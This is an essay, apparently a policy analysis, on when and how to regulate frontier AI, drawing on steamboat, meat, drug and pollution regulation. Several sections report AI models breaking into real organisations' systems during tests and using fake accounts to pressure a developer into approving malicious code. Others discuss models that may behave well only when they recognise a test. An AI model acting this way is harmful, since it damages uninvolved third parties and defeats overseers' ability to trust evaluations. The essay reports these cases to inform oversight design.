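American companies in 1964 were in a similar position, and making them publish their accounts raised their value. But publishing those accounts did not help anyone build a dangerous product, whereas Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. Inspection suits this problem better than full disclosure because an outsider can see the evidence and publish only a judgment. METR also kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers of air accident statistics in the 1920s had no such guide to what had been withheld.

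Some AI companies want common rules, as some meatpackers and airlines did, but their positions have changed quickly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that it was "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety", as Carpenter records. In 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the company warned the White House that even modest compliance duties could harm national security. By September 2026 it was endorsing slower development. Industry support makes a law easier to pass, which is a reason to legislate while the support lasts, provided the law does not simply give the companies what they want.

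### Accidents during safety tests

Accidents drew attention to steamboats and railways, and they now do the same for AI. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on 30 July that versions of its model Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

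That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A burst boiler was impossible to miss, but the developer did not notice this break-in for about seven months. An accident can lead to better AI rules only if someone keeps records and checks them. A duty to keep logs, search them and report the findings could therefore start early. It would be fairly cheap and would not require regulators to know which designs are safe.

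The incidents also harmed people who had no part in the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: they rationalised convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Customers have some reason to avoid a model with those faults, but they do not bear the losses of a stranger whose systems it enters. Harm to third parties is therefore an argument for earlier oversight, through liability or rules on how companies isolate their tests.

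Pollution control is a closer precedent for this kind of harm than meat inspection. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched American federal agencies systematically for models that an AI regulator might study. Their work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, scored each agency on five measures:

- the number of restrictions in its rules
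- the share of its staff with doctorates
- its fines on large companies
- how often its rules mention risk assessment
- how often its rules mention assessing uncertainty

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scored highest, with nearly twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve. Several other financial regulators also scored well. Experts interviewed for the study said that many of the EPA's rules deal with highly uncertain or infrequent risks.

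High scores identify agencies that are strict, expert or careful on paper, but do not show that their rules worked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached the 98th percentile, although American nuclear power is not a model of successful oversight. The word counts also picked up rules on growing hemp and sounding train horns, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues admit seem "amusingly irrelevant". They offer the list as cases to study and do not endorse any agency's approach.

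### Tests that a model can recognise

A steamboat boiler could not do better in a pressure test because an inspector was present. An AI model might.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, its usual practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Government testers can evidently cause accidents too,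 so rules on safe testing should cover them as well as companies.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Training may have improved them, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. The reason matters to a regulator because it determines whether more testing helps. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, ten runs have about a 10% chance of showing nothing wrong. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs to catch with 95% confidence. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating the test doesn't help. More bad products then pass inspection, nobody can say how many, and a pass can give false assurance.

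*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that medicines are easier to test than frontier AI. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, know how to measure it and can count it in large trials. AI testers have no comparable list of harms, so they look mainly for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

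The tests are weak, which is a reason to delay pass-or-fail licensing but also to fund better tests now. The American government paid for experiments on boilers before it first regulated them. In the meantime, regulators could combine several kinds of evidence, including studies of a model's internal workings and records of what it does after release.

### How quickly the models change

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months.

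The steamboat law took 14 years to get an effective boiler test and 33 to get a single national head for its inspectors. Congress replaced its weak pork inspection law in only seven months, but at METR's rate, AI models' time horizon would almost quadruple even in that time. It would grow about 22-fold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk uses of AI.

Other researchers have checked how reliable this measure is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that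 going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

A stronger objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability. METR's own results also show weaker performance on work that needs judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

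Developers can train a model more easily on tasks where a computer can check success, such as coding and mathematics. Breaking into a computer system also has a clear result, so some dangerous abilities may grow at METR's pace while adoption in offices and hospitals follows Naam's slower one. If so, a government that judged urgency by sales would act too late on hacking, and one that judged it by METR's chart might act too early on office software.

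Rapid technical progress also makes rules obsolete. Abiri cites estimates that training a model as capable as GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. Cheaper chips explain part of this fall, but better methods also reduce the number of calculations needed. Suppose that number fell tenfold in two years. If a model needed 10²⁶ calculations today, enough to meet California's training threshold, an equally capable model two years later would need only 10²⁵, and the law would not cover it.

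A government could handle both problems by giving the regulator its powers early and leaving technical details such as thresholds to rules it can revise. Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so the lessons from an early experiment could outweigh the harm it does. That seems plausible for models, which companies replace every few months, but less so for data centres, whose owners face much the same risk from changing rules as the builders of power stations did.

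### Danger before anything goes on sale

Inspectors of earlier technologies usually first saw a product when it reached customers, but an AI company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

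At double the earlier pace, a company makes a year's progress in six months. METR's uncertainty range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the same progress could take between four and nine months. A regulator that waits for a product launch might therefore act only after the company has used the model to build a more powerful one.

Unreleased models are also harder to store safely than unreleased drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug abandoned in development usually sits on a shelf, and few people would want to steal it. But a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model elsewhere.

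Oversight before sale has precedents. American reactors needed a construction permit, and drug companies need the FDA's permission before they test a new medicine on people. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that applies when a developer trains a model or uses it for research. These precedents make a strong case for acting earlier in a product's life, but they don't show that oversight reassures buyers, because the product has no buyers at that stage.

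### Why drug approval is a poor fit

A heart stent has one job, while the same AI model may write software, advise patients and help a criminal break into a bank, so it is hard to decide what a licence should cover. Users can also change a model's abilities by retraining it or connecting it to tools, and a business that does so may know less about the model than its developer does. A model's safeguards also affect what a test measures. The British institute tested Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so its results are for a different product from the one most customers use.

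Carpenter and Ezell compare frontier AI with the conditions that make drug approval workable:

| What drug approval relies on | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule or device | A model that others can modify |
| Known harms | Decades of data on side effects | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined |
| Tests that outsiders can observe | Registered trials in clinics and hospitals | Tests often inside the company, with uneven records |
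| Development that is hard to hide | Patents, prescriptions and insurers reveal new drugs | Very large training runs are visible, but small or foreign ones may not be |
| Professionals who control use | Doctors and other health professionals | Few equivalents so far |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk. Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing. A study of drugs approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. Banks face much closer supervision. The United States had more than 60,000 government bank examiners in 2022, while the EU's model evaluation unit began with 36 staff.

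Parts of drug regulation could still be useful for AI. Drug companies behave well towards the FDA partly because they will need its approval for their next product. AI companies release new models so often that this incentive could be stronger for them. Regulators could also borrow the surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Cancer drug trials often measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting for survival data. An AI test could similarly measure whether a model can carry out one difficult step of an attack.

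Carpenter and Ezell see lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, as a way to learn whether approval could work later. The FDA developed this way between 1906 and 1938, but Carpenter and Ezell do not assume that AI rules will improve similarly, because the history of regulation does not guarantee progress.

The generality of AI is therefore a reason to change the form of oversight more than its timing. A regulator of models should handle dangers that are present however a model is used, such as skill at hacking. The agencies that already regulate a particular setting could keep handling harms that depend on that setting, such as a wrong diagnosis, and they can wait to see how people use AI before acting.

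### The fear of losing a race

Frontier AI is easier to oversee because few companies build it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may only be practical in an industry with few producers. The leading AI companies also need huge data centres, which are difficult to hide. These are reasons to start oversight while the industry is still concentrated. But a small group of companies can more easily influence its regulator.

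Rivalry between countries is a bigger problem for the comparison. A steamboat law in America did not help foreign boats take passengers on the Mississippi, but American politicians fear that AI rules would help China. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this fear rests on three assumptions: that deregulation speeds up development significantly, that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, and that the lead adds more to the country's safety than the lack of safeguards takes away.

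Abiri gives fairly good evidence that leads have been short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. American companies attracted almost twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. However, users may stop noticing differences in everyday answers while a gap on harder tasks remains. Even a brief delay could also be enough to lose a short lead.

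Leads may also last longer if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company is three months ahead and its models double the pace of its research, while its rival's pace stays the same. After six months, the rival would be nine months behind. It could shorten that gap by copying methods or buying access to similar tools. METR's findings at Anthropic therefore weaken Abiri's first argument but do not refute it.

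The evidence that regulation causes little delay is mixed. China has required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, and 346 services had completed registration by March 2025. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with the leading developers while following these rules, which suggests that requiring a check before release does not always make companies fall behind. But the process delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months, and Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without it. The rules cover political content as well as safety, and do not apply to models that a company uses only for its own research.

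Several of Abiri's other examples are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Abiri cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth as evidence on AI, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but both companies received large government subsidies, and no estimate shows how they would have done without the standards.

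FDA review times are a more useful comparison. The median review time for new drugs was 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. It fell to about 9.9 months after further reforms in 2012. An agency can evidently shorten its reviews a great deal without abolishing them. But ten months would still be far too long for an AI model that its developer expects to replace in six months.

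Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can cause harm, and cites the heavy costs America's 2010 banking law imposed on small banks. The fear of a race is therefore a better argument for fast, well-staffed oversight than for no oversight. It is also a reason for countries to agree on minimum standards. Competition does not always lower standards. European drug regulators, for example, moved towards America's stricter approach. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that identical rules everywhere would prevent governments from learning from one another's mistakes.

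### Harm too large to learn from

Steamboat explosions killed thousands of people, but the industry and the government survived, and Congress was able to correct the law. Some feared harms from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, might leave much less opportunity for correction. Carpenter and Ezell call this a problem for their own step-by-step approach, because the worst risks may create conditions that are hard to escape.

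People who agree on everything else may still disagree about waiting to regulate, because the decision can depend on a very small probability. Suppose a year's delay would let a government write rules worth an extra $10 billion to society, but would also add a small chance of a permanent disaster costing $20 trillion. Waiting is worthwhile only if that added chance is below 1 in 2,000, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event anywhere near that precisely.

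This uncertainty supports early limits on a short list of harms that nobody could undo, but it does not justify every possible restriction. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest rule merely because somebody can imagine the end of the world, since people would also respond to a disaster as it developed. Rules for ordinary faults, such as software that gives customers wrong answers, can wait until there is more experience with them.

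### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the older comparisons hold rather well. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Electric motors did little for factory output until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and businesses to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to learn.

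They advocate resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and repairing harm. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against hacking and disease. They oppose rules that restrict advanced models to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one company failed.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster change, replied that people were already adopting AI far more quickly than earlier technologies. It also argued that AI could transform AI research inside a few companies without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise. If that is right, the electricity comparison leaves out the research inside those companies, where change would be fastest.

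The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the forecasters, since research can speed up inside one company while most businesses change slowly. METR's tests of judgment support Narayanan and Kapoor. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. The break-ins during testing fit both accounts. A misconfigured test is a familiar kind of security failure with a familiar remedy, but a model can find other systems to break into, and a steamboat boiler had no comparable ability.

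In late 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of points they agreed on. They supported greater transparency and wanted governments to watch for secret, rapid progress driven by AI inside a company. Both sides therefore support giving governments early access to information, but they remain much further apart on whether a government should stop a company from training a model that has not yet harmed anyone.
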